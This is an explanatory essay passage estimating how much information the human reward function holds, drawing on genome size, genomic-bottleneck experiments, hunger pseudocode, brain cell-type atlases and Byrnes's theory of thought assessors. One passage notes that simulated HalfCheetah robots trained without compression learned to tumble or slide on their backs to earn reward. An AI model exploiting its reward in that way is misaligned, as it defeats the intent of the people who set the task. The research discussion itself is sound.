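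Their worked example takes an effective population of 10,000, k = 2 and a low cost of 0.03 bits. The bound is 600 bits per generation, or 600 million bits in a million generations, which is a tenth of the genome's full capacity. They think it unlikely that the genome gained this much information, because some selection was probably strong and some later selection probably undid earlier gains. At the same cost, the early limit would allow 30,000 bits in a million generations.

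These rates also limit how much new information the genome could have gained since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. If the split was about 6 million years ago and a generation takes about 25 years, some 250,000 generations have passed. The fast bound would allow 150 million new bits in that time, more than Yudkowsky's figure for the entire wiring of the brain. The slow bound would allow 7,500 bits, equivalent to about 940 characters of text. The true limit is somewhere between these, so arguments from the speed of evolution neither rule out large human additions to the reward function nor show that there were any.

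Mutation also limits how much information a genome can keep. Early work put the limit at about 1/μ functional sites, where μ is the chance that a site mutates in one generation. For humans μ is roughly one in 100 million, which would allow 100 million sites, less than half of what Rands and colleagues estimate. But Hledík and colleagues find that a population can maintain far more when selection is weak and there is recombination, so genome length is probably a tighter limit than mutation.

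One of their simulations shows how weak selection does this. Each individual has 1,000 sites, each with two possible variants, and selection slightly favours one variant at every site. The variants' frequencies end up so close to chance that each site holds only about 0.09 bits, but together the sites hold 88 bits, enough to shift the trait they control far from its random value. A search for constrained DNA would probably miss sites like these. If human drives depend on many of them, the constrained share of the genome could leave out some of the relevant information, even though it overcounts elsewhere.

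### The genomic bottleneck

Neither 60 million bits nor 6 billion is nearly enough to list the brain's connections one by one. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, estimate that a list for the human cortex alone would take at least 10¹⁵ bits. The genome of the worm *C. elegans* could hold 200 million bits, far more than the roughly 90,000 needed for a table of every possible connection among its 302 neurons. In larger animals, the genome can specify only rules for connecting neurons. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck. He argues that animals still inherit a great deal of ability, citing colts, which can walk within hours of birth, and spiders, which are born ready to hunt.

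Rewards may depend on inherited abilities too. A reward for looking at faces needs a crude face detector, and every such detector takes up part of the genome's capacity. The experiments by Shuvaev and colleagues give some idea of how much capacity a detector might need.

Shuvaev and colleagues used two neural networks. The large one performs a task, such as recognising handwritten digits. The small one, which stands in for the genome, takes binary labels for two neurons of the large network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of connected neurons sets all the connection strengths in the large network. They trained the large network briefly on the task, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connections as closely as possible. They rebuilt the large network from the small one's output and repeated the process, 500 times for the digits.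 Finally, they tested a newly rebuilt large network without further training.

| Task | Compression | Score without further training | Score of a normally trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10 per cent on each task. Shuffling the digit network's connections lowered its score to this level, so the small network must have captured more than the general spread of connection strengths.

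The method also worked for behaviour. In the video game BeamRider, a network with 3.3 million parameters, compressed 492-fold, played nearly as well before training as after it, and it still did very well at about 3,500-fold compression. With 4.9-fold compression, a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah did nearly as well on its first attempt as a trained one. It also ran normally, whereas robots trained without compression often learned to tumble forward or slide along on their backs. Compression seems to have favoured general solutions over odd tricks that happened to earn reward.

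The small network for digits has 1,973 parameters, or about 63,000 bits at 32 bits each. The one for photographs needs about 15,000, or nearly half a million bits. A hundred recognisers would take about 6 million bits at the size of the digit network and 49 million at the size of the photograph network. Wentworth's hundred fuzzy detectors would therefore fit into Yudkowsky's 60 million bits, but might leave little room for anything else. The comparison is very loose, because an innate detector can be much cruder than these networks and 32 bits per parameter is generous.

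DNA also doesn't work like the small network. Shuvaev and colleagues concede that their procedure is biologically unrealistic, because it copies what each large network has learned back into its "genome". They used it because it is much faster than random mutation. The inherited ability was quite narrow. A network built to recognise digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than a blank one.

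### Inheriting behaviour or inheriting rewards

The HalfCheetah network inherits a way of running. An animal could instead inherit a reward for moving fast and learn to run. The reward function's share of the 60 million bits depends on how evolution divides them among rewards, ready-made behaviour and the design of the learning system.

Zador expects the balance between innate and learned behaviour to depend on how quickly the environment changes. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it would have to learn where the local groves are. An inherited reward is useful for this kind of learning, because fruit tastes sweet wherever it grows. In Singh and colleagues' hunger-and-thirst simulation, an inherited route to the food and water would have been unreliable, but a 12-bit choice of rewards worked well.

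In a 1991 simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman, evolution shaped two networks instead of a table. Each creature inherited a fixed network that judged how good its situation was and a second network that chose its actions. During its life, the creature adjusted the second network to get better judgements from the first. Populations that could both evolve and learn did better than those that could do only one.

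Evolved policy gradients, a later method from OpenAI, evolves a loss function, the quantity a learner tries to reduce. In an inner loop, a simulated robot starts from scratch and learns a task using the current loss function. An outer loop measures how well the robot performs after learning and adjusts the loss function so that later robots learn better. In one test, the outer loop evolved a loss function for four-legged "ants" that had to reach targets in the right half of an arena. The researchers then froze the loss function and put a target in the left half, and new ants learned to walk left. Ants trained with RL², a rival method that learns an adaptable policy directly, kept going right.

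This result suggests that an inherited standard of success can carry over to situations where inherited behaviour fails. But the evolved loss function was much less general than a standard hand-written one. It suited only one small family of tasks, and OpenAI did not expect it to help with a game like Space Invaders. It also contained much of the learning algorithm, so it was not purely a reward function. The genome may also mix reward function and learning algorithm, in which case there would be no exact number of bits for reward alone.

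None of these simulations can show how many of the human genome's bits specify reward, because the programmers decided in advance which parts could evolve. Singh and colleagues let only the rewards vary, while Shuvaev and colleagues compressed only the connections. The genome's size is compatible with reward taking up a tenth of Yudkowsky's 60 million bits, which is 6 million, or half of them, which is 30 million.

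### What the egg and the environment contribute

The human reward function might take more bits to describe than the genome contains if the egg, the womb or the child's surroundings also carry information about what humans find rewarding. DNA does nothing without a cell to read it, and the egg contains proteins and other molecules from the mother. The embryo then grows in a womb, and the child grows up in a world with gravity, faces and other people.

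The egg is probably the smaller problem. The mother's cells made most of its contents by following her own genome, so most of the information in those contents is already in human DNA. Much of the machinery that reads DNA also works the same way in a mouse, so it can't explain why human rewards differ from a mouse's. Exceptions include chemical marks on the DNA that can affect which genes are active, but nobody has shown that these contain much information about rewards.

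The environment is harder to dismiss as a source of this information. *Lost in translation* argues that human brains can share a structure only where the genome, the environment and their interaction specify it identically for everyone. Since environments vary so much, the genome must account for most of what people's brains have in common. But some parts of the environment hardly vary. Almost every baby has carers with faces and voices, so evolved rules can depend on them. A rule that rewards a baby for looking at things that respond to it might be enough to interest the baby in people, without any description of a person in the genome.

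Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows with tunnels of different lengths and shapes. Zador reports that a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents, which is some evidence that upbringing matters less than one might think. But fostering doesn't change the egg, and both species grow up with soil to dig in, so the egg and the soil could still matter.

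Relying on the environment can also require more innate information. Yudkowsky gives the example of an animal that grows a thicker coat in cold weather. This animal needs a cold sensor and a way to respond to it, on top of everything needed to grow the same coat all year round. Similarly, a child who learns values from its parents needs innate circuits that make it respond to them in the right way, and these circuits count towards the genome's total.

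The genome's size is therefore an upper limit on the information needed by someone who already has a human egg and an ordinary human environment. A programmer who wants to write the reward function in Python has neither. The programmer could write a simulator of cells and embryos and run the DNA on it. This simulator is the interpreter whose length the invariance theorem treats as a constant, and it might well be longer than 60 million bits. The programmer could instead describe the finished circuits directly. That description could be far shorter than the DNA, because it would only have to specify what a circuit for sweetness does, not how it grows.

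## Estimates from circuits: drives, pseudocode and cell types

A programmer could write that direct description by listing the innate drives and writing each one as a rule, then count the lines. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, list pain, hunger, thirst, itch, nausea, bitter tastes, loneliness and embarrassment as innate aversions. They also count compassion, social bonding and curiosity as innate drives. These are everyday words, and Byrnes doubts that innate circuits match English words for emotions one to one. Compassion, for example, might depend on several circuits, each of which also does other things. The number of rules is therefore hard to guess, but we can estimate how long one would be.

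### Hunger in ten lines

Hunger is a convenient drive to start with because interest in obesity has led to a lot of research on it. In the arcuate nucleus, at the base of the hypothalamus, one group of neurons releases neuropeptide Y (NPY) and agouti-related peptide (AgRP), short chains of amino acids that carry signals in the brain. Mice eat voraciously when researchers stimulate these neurons and stop eating when researchers destroy them in adulthood, according to *NPY mediates the rapid feeding and glucose metabolism regulatory functions*.

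The neurons respond to several signals about the body's energy supply. Leptin and insulin inhibit them, while ghrelin, a hormone released by the empty stomach, excites them. *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* names low glucose and taste as further signals. The neurons also react when a mouse notices food, and *Ghrelin signalling in AgRP neurons links metabolic state to the sensory regulation* (So, Hu and colleagues, 2023) connects this reaction with ghrelin.

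When active, these neurons make a mouse eat, make its body less responsive to insulin whether or not it eats, and reduce the energy it uses. Byrnes's sketch of what an animal's brain should do when close to starving also includes a higher tolerance of pain and a weaker sex drive. Graebner, Iyer and Carter (2015), in *Understanding how discrete populations of hypothalamic neurons orchestrate complicated behavioral states*, explain that a single population can have so many effects because it sends separate connections to different parts of the brain. They think the main difficulty is finding out what each connection does.

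In pseudocode, which looks like a program but only has to make sense to people, the rule might be:

```
need = A*(LEPTIN_SET - leptin) + B*ghrelin - C*insulin
if glucose < GLUCOSE_MIN: need = need + D
if food_detected: need = E*need
if need > 0:
    reward_for_eating = F*need
    discomfort = G*need
    energy_use = energy_use - H*need
    insulin_response = insulin_response - I*need
    pain = pain - J*need
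    sex_drive = sex_drive - K*need
```

The capitals stand for 13 numbers that evolution would have to set. At 8 bits each, they take 104 bits. The text has about 340 characters, or 2,700 bits. It is that long mostly because its variable names are written for people to read.

Only lines 5 and 6 are about reward in the narrow sense, and researchers disagree about them. According to *Obesity*, a review of the subject, one group found that activating the neurons is highly rewarding as long as food is available, while another found that it is unpleasant when there is no food. *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice* (Cassano, Barrile and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for the reward line. Dropping either line would shorten the rule by only 30 characters at most, but a hungry animal that enjoys its food more is in a very different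 situation from one that eats to stop feeling bad.

Line 3 is also too simple. Food cues quieten the neurons before the mouse swallows anything, so E is below 1. Taken literally, line 3 would then weaken the reward for eating just as the food arrives. The real circuit must do something the ten lines leave out. NPY may be part of the explanation, because neuropeptides typically last for minutes, which might be long enough to keep a mouse eating after the neurons go quiet.

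The rule is less closely tied to this group of neurons than the pseudocode suggests. Adult mice starve to death without these neurons, but *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* cites experiments in which destroying them in newborn mice had very little effect on feeding. Mice without working genes for AgRP and NPY also eat more or less normally. A young brain can apparently produce hunger some other way, so counting circuits might mean counting the same rule twice.

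### One formula for many bodily needs

Hunger, thirst and the need for warmth have a similar structure, so a program might cover all of them with one formula. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed such a formula in 2014. They describe the state of the body, H, as a list of levels hᵢ, such as its glucose, water and temperature. Each level has a set point hᵢ*, and the drive D measures how far the body as a whole is from its set points:

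D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The reward for a step is the amount by which this distance falls:

r = D(H before) − D(H after)

The exponents n and m determine how needs of different sizes add up. For example, with n = 4 and m = 2, a snack that reduces the energy gap by one unit gives a reward of 100 − 81 = 19 to an animal whose only need is an energy gap of 10. If the gap is only 3, the reward is 9 − 4 = 5. If that second animal also has a water gap of 3, the reward falls to about 2.9, because the snack does nothing for its thirst, which is now the larger need. The formula therefore makes food more rewarding to a hungrier animal and less rewarding to a thirsty one, without a separate rule for either effect.

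The formula needs ten set points and two exponents to cover ten bodily levels. It probably also needs ten scaling factors, since a degree of temperature and a gram of salt can't be compared directly. That makes 22 numbers, or 176 bits at 8 bits each, plus a line or two of code.

This reward is nearly all potential shaping. If the potential Φ is −D, so that a state scores higher when the body is closer to its set points, we can rewrite the reward as

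r = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) − (1 − γ)D(s′)

The first two terms are the shaping term, which does not affect the best policy. The remainder is a penalty for being away from the set points, equal to 1 per cent of the distance at each step when the discount factor is 0.99. Keramati and Gutkin proved that maximising their reward amounts to keeping the body stable, provided that the animal discounts the future.

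The formula leaves out a lot. Water quenches thirst well before most of it reaches the blood, so an animal that had to wait for its water level to change would get the reward too late. Keramati and Gutkin therefore let the animal estimate from taste and other sensations how food or drink will affect its body. Those estimates also require information, some of it innate. It also isn't obvious what the set point would be for curiosity or for the pain of a burn.

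### Two guesses in lines of code

Byrnes worked through the NPY/AgRP neurons in a similar way, then guessed that reasonably comprehensive pseudocode for the human hypothalamus might be a few thousand lines long. He calls this a low-confidence feeling, but he does rule out millions of lines. His reasons are that the neurons' inputs and outputs make evolutionary sense once someone has worked them out, and that about 25,000 genes have to build the entire brain and body.

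The other guess comes from Dwarkesh Patel, host of the December 2025 podcast *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. He wondered how a genome with so little room could specify an intelligent brain, and suggested that much of what evolution found might be reward functions. In Python a reward function is "literally a line", so a thousand of them would not take up much space. Marblestone agreed, but added that the genome also has to specify the learning algorithm, the basic architecture of the learning subsystem, and rules about spiders, friends, mothers, mating and eye contact. When Patel asked how much DNA all this takes, Marblestone said he didn't know.

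The hunger rule averages 34 characters a line, so 40 seems about right for an estimate. At that length, a thousand lines come to 40 kB, or 320,000 bits, and three thousand to 120 kB, or 960,000 bits. Ordinary compression programs often shrink source code to about a quarter of its size. Even uncompressed, 120 kB is less than 2 per cent of Yudkowsky's 7.5 MB for the wiring of the whole brain. A million lines would take 40 MB, more than five times his figure.

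The two guesses are about different things. Byrnes's figure covers everything the hypothalamus does, including controlling growth and milk production, but leaves out the brainstem. He thinks more of the low-level processing happens there, such as which muscles to contract when vomiting. Patel's figure covers rewards wherever they are, but assumes that each takes one line. If a typical drive were as complicated as hunger, a thousand lines would cover only about a hundred drives, and three thousand would cover about three hundred. Three hundred is more than most lists contain, although social drives might well need longer rules than hunger does.

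The guesses are not independent either, because Patel was responding to Marblestone's account of Byrnes's theory. Neither Byrnes nor Patel claims to have written the program.

### Thousands of cell types

Marblestone's main evidence for a long list of innate rules comes from counts of cell types. In 2023 a network of laboratories published atlases of the mouse brain. They sequenced the RNA in single cells to see which genes each cell was using, and a program grouped cells with similar patterns into types. Further measurements on brain slices showed where each type sits. Siegel's *Scientists unveil first complete cellular map of adult mouse brain* reports over 5,300 types, from 32 million cells.

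The atlases show the greatest variety of cell types deep in the brain, in the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum. Areas of the cortex largely repeat the same types with modest local differences, and much the same is true of the hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum. Many neuroscientists had expected the cortex to have the greatest variety. Richard Masland, who studied the retina, once estimated that the cortex alone might contain 1,000 types. Hongkui Zeng, who directs the Allen Institute for Brain Science, recalls in The Scientist's *A cell by cell map of the entire mouse brain* that the researchers had assumed the rest of the brain would resemble the cortex.

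For a 2023 atlas of the human brain, Kimberly Siletti and colleagues sampled more than three million cell nuclei from about a hundred places and also found great variety below the cortex. John Tadross and colleagues' 2025 map of the human hypothalamus distinguishes 452 cell types. Most of its neurons have recognisable counterparts in mice, but some do not, including some that suppress appetite.

Chen and Macosko explain the pattern with Byrnes's two subsystems. They compare the number of neurons in each region of the mouse brain with the number of types, and describe the relationship with a power law:

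types = c × neuronsᵇ

An exponent b below 1 means that regions with more neurons have fewer types per neuron, and an exponent above 1 means that they have more. A region with ten times as many neurons would have 1.6 times as many types if b were 0.2, and 16 times as many if b were 1.2. Chen and Macosko report an exponent below 1 for the learning subsystem and above 1 for the steering subsystem.

In Chen and Macosko's account, a cortex can become more capable by adding copies of the same circuit, much as engineers enlarge a neural network. This would also explain how the human cortex became twice the size of a chimpanzee's in about 6 million years, since extra copies need few new instructions. A steering subsystem, however, needs a new circuit for each new job. They compare it to "business logic", programmers' term for code that handles specific requirements one by one, such as the forms a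 California tax return needs.

Patel asked Marblestone why a reward function might need a separate cell type for each job. Marblestone answered that an innate circuit has to connect particular neurons without learning, most likely by having them carry proteins that recognise each other. Neurons that carry different proteins are different cell types. In the cortex, learning largely determines which neurons connect, so the wiring needs fewer innate instructions, just as the code for an eight-layer network is hardly longer than the code for a three-layer one.

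The scaling law is weaker evidence than the atlases. Part of the difference between the exponents only reflects the fact that cortical regions share cell types. Merging two cortical areas that contain the same 100 types doubles the neurons but adds no types, which looks like an exponent of 0. Merging two brainstem regions that each have 100 types, with none in common, doubles both neurons and types, which looks like an exponent of 1. Only an exponent above 1 shows that larger steering regions are more varied for their size, and that exponent could change if anatomists drew the boundaries elsewhere.

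Chen and Macosko's preprint has not been peer reviewed. It is also not an independent test of Byrnes's theory, because they took the subsystem idea from him and thank him for help with the writing. Their division differs from his in one place, with the pallidum in the steering subsystem, while he assigns most of the surrounding structures to the learning subsystem. Neither of their lists includes the thalamus, which is also rich in cell types. But the researchers who made the atlases mostly expected something else, so the basic pattern is hard to attribute to wishful thinking.

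### From cell types to bits

One way to turn these counts into bits is to imagine a table that states, for every pair of types, whether the first connects to the second. For 5,000 types there are 25 million pairs, counting each direction separately, so the table takes 25 million bits, or 3.1 MB. If only a small share p of the pairs connect, a good code needs fewer bits for each pair on average:

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

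| Share of pairs that connect | Bits per pair | Size of the table |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 3.1 MB |
| 10% | 0.47 | 1.5 MB |
| 1% | 0.081 | 250 kB |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 36 kB |

Nobody knows the true share for the whole brain. The table also treats every connection as the same. At 1 per cent there are 250,000 connections, and storing an 8-bit strength for each would add 250 kB.

For the 452 types in the human hypothalamus, the plain table takes 26 kB, which compresses to about 2 kB if 1 per cent of pairs connect. A coarser map of actual connections exists for the rat. In 2019 Larry Swanson and colleagues divided the rat hypothalamus into 65 regions on each side and collected the evidence on how they connect. Of 16,770 possible links, 7,982 exist. Recording whether each possible link exists takes about 2 kB, and compression would save almost nothing because nearly half of them do.

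That 2 kB map is short because it lumps very different neurons together. The arcuate nucleus alone contains at least a dozen groups of neurons, including the hunger neurons, groups that control growth hormone, groups that help time ovulation, and a group that suppresses feeding. The map doesn't show which of these groups a given connection comes from, so no one could reconstruct the hunger rule from it alone.

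DNA doesn't contain a table of pairs. If recognition proteins do the wiring, as Marblestone suggests, the genome only has to specify which proteins each cell type carries. With 100 such proteins, a list of which types have which would take 500,000 bits, and a table of which proteins bind to which would take another 10,000. The total is 64 kB, about a quarter of the sparse table's size. This works only for wiring patterns that follow from such protein labels, but evolution could hardly have produced any others. The small network in Shuvaev and colleagues' experiments uses the same approach.

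A complete wiring diagram would leave out many of the hypothalamus's signals. Most neurotransmitters act across a narrow gap and disappear within milliseconds, but neuropeptides can drift away from the neuron that released them and affect any cell with the right receptor. Gareth Leng, a longtime hypothalamus researcher, thinks where these receptors are matters more for behaviour than how neurons are connected. Scientists know of more than a hundred neuropeptides. Recording which of 100 peptides each of 5,000 cell types releases, and which it responds to, would take a million bits, or 125 kB, before compression.

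### How much of this is reward?

The steering subsystem does more than issue rewards. Swallowing, for example, depends on a brainstem circuit that activates dozens of muscles in sequence, coordinates with breathing to keep food out of the airway, and responds to what is in the mouth and stomach. Chen and Macosko, who mention swallowing as one of hundreds of such patterns, still call the whole steering subsystem the organism's reward function. But the muscle sequence for swallowing does not drive learning, and neither does the rhythm of breathing, though the distress of suffocating does.

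The part of the sparse wiring table that concerns reward would come to 25 kB if it were a tenth of the table, or 125 kB if it were half. In rodents, researchers have produced thirst, itch, nausea and even signs of loneliness by stimulating specific groups of cells. But they have tested only a small fraction of the cell types this way, so nobody yet knows what most of them are for.

The number of cell types depends partly on how finely researchers choose to divide them. The Allen Institute's mouse atlas divides cells into 34 classes, then 338 subclasses, 1,201 supertypes and finally 5,322 clusters. Siletti and colleagues' human atlas similarly has 461 clusters or 3,313 subclusters. The estimated size of the wiring table grows with the square of the number of types, so it is 14 kB for the mouse subclasses but 3.5 MB for the mouse clusters.

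Some of the finest divisions between cell types may not be meaningful. Neurons that make a lot of the appetite-suppressing peptide α-MSH also tend to make a little NPY and AgRP, which have the opposite effect. Leng suspects that evolution never eliminated this small output because it does no harm. A clustering program could classify cells as a separate type because of a harmless difference like this. Cells can also differ because they come from different parts of the embryo, or because the animal was hungry or in heat when it died. However, many types deep in the brain are so rare that atlases may still have missed some.

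Even a perfect count of cell types would not give the number of rules. The NPY/AgRP neurons make up one or a handful of the 5,322 clusters, yet their rule has at least six effects. In rats, one population of oxytocin neurons helps control several unrelated processes, including milk release. Conversely, hunger also involves the α-MSH neurons, which are a different type, and several more types in the brainstem. So 5,000 types could correspond to far fewer than 5,000 rules, or to more.

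The rules also need variables that change over a lifetime. Puberty alters what people find rewarding, and in mice, body fat and winning fights can change how strongly steering circuits respond. Chen and Macosko compare this to updating a variable in business logic. The genome has to specify the variable and what changes it, which would add perhaps a few lines to each rule, but it doesn't need a second set of rewards for adults.

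### Does the cortex learn from scratch?

All these counts rest on Byrnes's assumption that the cortex learns from scratch and so contributes no rewards of its own. Cortical areas that do very different things, such as those for vision, language and mathematics, have similar cell types, which is some evidence for his view.

Stronger evidence comes from experiments that change the cortex's input. Mriganka Sur and colleagues rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the thalamus that normally serves hearing. Their auditory cortex then developed neurons that responded to lines at particular angles, as neurons in the visual cortex do. Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues raised monkeys without letting them see any faces, and the monkeys did not develop the patches of cortex, normally present in monkeys, that respond mainly to faces.

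Evidence also suggests that basic rewards don't need a cortex. Jaak Panksepp and colleagues removed the cortex of newborn rats and found that the young rats still played with one another. Children born with almost no cortex can smile, laugh and show distress, as Björn Merker described after spending time with several of them and their families.

However, the cortex already has considerable structure at birth. Chemical gradients in the embryo mark out its main areas before it receives much sensory input. And in 2020 Apurva Ratan Murty, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues found that people blind from birth have a patch of cortex that responds to faces they explore with their fingers, in roughly the same place as the face patch of sighted people. Byrnes can accept much of this, because his theory allows the genome to determine which areas connect to which, and that wiring could lead people to learn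 about faces in the same place even by touch. But the more the innate wiring determines what an area will learn, the less informative it is to say that the area learned it from scratch.

The amygdala, which Byrnes places in the learning subsystem, is a more direct problem for the bit count. Mice avoid the smell of foxes even if they have never met one. Cory Root and colleagues reported in 2014 that silencing neurons in one part of the amygdala eliminated this avoidance. If that part contains an innate response, at least some of what evolution specified lies outside the hypothalamus and brainstem.

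Innate features of the cortex would make the reward function longer only if they were likes and dislikes, or detectors that only a reward rule uses. Marblestone mentions work by Doris Tsao on vision systems that start with assumptions about how surfaces bound objects and hide one another. If evolution built such assumptions into the visual cortex, they would be innate knowledge and would belong to the model of the world, W. A count of cell types could easily miss innate likes, dislikes and detectors, because two patches of cortex can have the same types of neuron and still differ in how those neurons connect.

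### The detectors that the code leaves out

The third line of the hunger rule contains the word "food_detected", which is 13 characters long, but the code to recognise food by sight or smell would be much longer. The pseudocode can be short because, like AlphaZero's scoring rule, it calls on code that has to be written separately.

Marblestone's own example is a rule that triggers a flinch if the superior colliculus detects something skittering and the skin has goosebumps. The rule fits on one line only because the skittering detector is specified elsewhere. In their conversation, Patel said the whole system seems complicated if the rules for spiders and for love both have to plug into an innate visual system. Marblestone agreed, and took this as a reason to expect that much of the genome goes into wiring the steering subsystem. He also listed systems for hearing, touch and navigation, and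 pointed out that even a fly has innate circuits that compute which way it is facing.

Such detectors could easily take up more space than the rules. Shuvaev and colleagues' small network for digits, at 8 kB, takes up as much space as 200 lines of code. Fifteen detectors of that size would match Byrnes's few thousand lines for the whole hypothalamus. But detectors could share their early stages, since detecting edges and movement helps to find both spiders and faces.

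Some detectors can also be very crude. A mouse runs for cover when a dark shape expands in the upper part of its view, because such a shape is often a bird coming down on it. A program to detect this needs to do little more than compare the size of the dark area overhead now with its size a moment ago. Part of the detection happens before the signal reaches the brain, because the mouse retina contains cells that respond specifically to approaching objects. But short detectors make mistakes. The mouse will also run from a dark disc growing on a screen, and a person may flinch at a dry leaf blowing across the floor.

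## How innate circuits can reward things the genome cannot name

A crude detector is enough to make someone flinch at a skittering shape, but many of the things people care about most can't be recognised by their shape. In his conversation with Patel, Marblestone imagined the AI researcher Yann LeCun listening to the podcast and hearing him describe LeCun's ideas badly. Marblestone would feel ashamed and want to hide. Angering an important member of the tribe could be dangerous for our ancestors, so evolution would have favoured people who found it unpleasant. But humans evolved before there were podcasts or scientists, and no gene can encode the concept "scientist" or specify which neurons will come to represent it.

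Brains have no numbered list of concepts like the one that let the robot's reward pick out a friend in 20 bits. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes compares what the cortex learns to a huge set of unlabelled entries, such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". Knowing which region of the cortex to look in helps only a little, because hearing that Xiu thinks you're cute involves much the same kinds of data as hearing that Fang does, but the two can feel completely different. Asterisk describes this as a version of the symbol grounding problem, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's name for the question of how symbols connect to things in the world.

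### Turner's inaccessibility argument

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued that the genome cannot solve this problem directly for most concepts. Suppose engineers want an AI to value trees. Once trained, the AI will have some concept of a tree, but nobody knows beforehand which parts of its network will encode that concept, or how. So the engineers can't write a program in advance that reads the AI's estimate of the number of trees from its network.

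Turner thinks the same problem applies to the concept of death. People learn the concept during their lives, but the genome has to specify its circuits beforehand, and the neurons that end up encoding it will probably not be in a predictable place. If all of this is true, no innate circuit can fire when, and only when, someone is thinking about death. The same goes for thoughts about family, power, sunk costs or cheating on a partner.

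Direct sensory signals are an exception. The cells that carry signals out of the eye are in a predictable place, so the genome could wire a detector for cute faces to them and attach a reward. Turner concludes that most human values and biases arise indirectly, from simple rewards like this one combined with the brain's learning rules and general layout. He put the chance that innate circuits directly detect several interesting kinds of thought at about 4 per cent, raised it to 8 after talking to Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, and later lowered it to 3.

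The premise that learned concepts don't form in predictable places is the easiest to attack. Perhaps everyone's cortex learns edges in one area, shapes in the next and people a fixed distance further on. Turner replies that people blind from birth have very different functional areas but still care about other people. Ratan Murty, Kanwisher and colleagues found a face patch in blind people in roughly the usual place, which is evidence against his reply. But a patch that responds to faces in general can't distinguish Xiu from Fang, and it is even less useful for finding the concept "admired scientist".

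Other critics suggested ways to find a concept without knowing in advance where it is in the brain. The genome could store a few compressed examples, and the brain could then connect a reward to whichever neurons respond to them most strongly. Ten pictures of trees might be enough to locate "tree". For death, the examples might be what follows serious illness, what resembles dreamless sleep, and what stops other people from doing anything. Turner replied that many of these hints are themselves concepts the genome would have to find. One of his allies added that children often have to learn from adults that death isn't a long sleep, and that people can fear death simply because it is bad for everything else they value.

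Another critic gave the example of imprinting. A newly hatched chick follows any large moving thing that stays nearby, which is nearly always its mother, and so learns to recognise her. In unusual surroundings, the same rule leads the chick to attach to a human or a glider. This critic thinks attraction, jealousy and empathy develop in a similar way from more elaborate cues. Turner accepts the account of imprinting, but points out that imprinting starts from something the chick can see. He could not think of a similar cue that would reliably indicate that someone is cheating you.

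A third reply is that control systems for hunger and danger evolved long before the cortex, which learns to predict the bodily states those systems regulate. Thinking about a dangerous-looking man with a weapon can therefore set off a fear response, even though no innate circuit contains a description of a weapon. Turner agreed that he should have discussed these older systems, but asked for evidence that they give the genome access to abstract concepts.

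Part of the dispute is about the word "directly". One commenter couldn't tell whether he disagreed with Turner's view or only with its wording, since what one person calls a roundabout method another might call direct specification. The word makes little difference to conditional complexity, because a roundabout rule counts at its own length as long as an ordinary brain in an ordinary environment reliably turns it into the right reward. Someone else proposed looking for a gene variant that affects only how people think about, say, seeking power. Finding one would show that the genome has fine control over that concept by some route, though it would be hard to prove that the variant did nothing else.

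### From a flinch to the word "spider"

Byrnes's thought assessors are one such indirect method. His standard example is the fear of spiders, which Marblestone also used to explain the theory to Patel.

An innate circuit detects something small and dark moving quickly towards the body, and the person flinches. According to the theory, a group of neurons in the hypothalamus or brainstem is active during the flinch, and the person gets a negative reward. At first, only the sight of such a shape triggers this response.

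Meanwhile, a thought assessor, perhaps in the amygdala, receives signals from many cortical neurons and guesses whether a flinch is about to happen. A moment later the flinch neurons supply the right answer, and the difference between the two adjusts the assessor. The simplest learning rule of this type is

o = Σ wᵢcᵢ

wᵢ → wᵢ + η(s − o)cᵢ

where cᵢ is the activity of one cortical input, wᵢ is the weight the assessor gives it, o is the guess, s is 1 if there was a flinch and 0 if there wasn't, and η sets the speed of learning. Suppose η is 0.2 and the concept "spider" is the only input active at each flinch, with an activity of 1. Its weight goes from 0 to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.49, and after ten flinches it is 0.89. Inputs that have nothing to do with flinching end up with weights near zero. Byrnes's theory needs a rule that learns from errors, but not this particular one.

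If the person was daydreaming about Taylor Swift when the spider appeared, the assessor could learn to connect her with flinching. Byrnes therefore thinks the innate detector also forces the person's attention onto the spider. He adds that this assessor learns only while the person is attending to what they see, so daydreams can activate it but not retrain it.

Later, somebody says, "There's a spider on your back." The innate detector has nothing to respond to, but the word "spider" activates the learned concept, which activates the assessor. If the steering subsystem has no better information, it acts as if the assessor's guess were correct, which Byrnes calls "defer-to-predictor mode". The person tenses up and gets a negative reward without having seen or felt a spider. The steering subsystem can override the guess when its own senses give a clear answer.

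A value function lets an animal avoid whatever predicts a punishment, but in *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that the reward circuit also needs to use the guess. Suppose only a visible spider produced a negative reward. Someone who saw one could close their eyes and feel better, and over time they would learn that spiders out of sight are fine. To stay worried about a spider behind the sofa, they need to get the negative reward from believing that it's there.

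Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of assessors, each predicting a different signal, such as a sweet taste, goosebumps or crying. Together they turn any thought into a list of scores in a fixed order, so an innate rule can refer to the flinch score even though the concepts that raise it differ from person to person.

| Part | What the genome specifies | What the person learns |
|---|---|---|
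| Detector | Which shapes and movements trigger it | Little or nothing |
| Flinch | The movement and the negative reward | Little or nothing |
| Assessor | Where its inputs come from, which signal trains it, how it learns | The weight of each input |
| Cortex | The general layout and learning rules | What spiders are, and the word for them |
| Reward rule | When to accept the assessor's guess and when to override it | Nothing |

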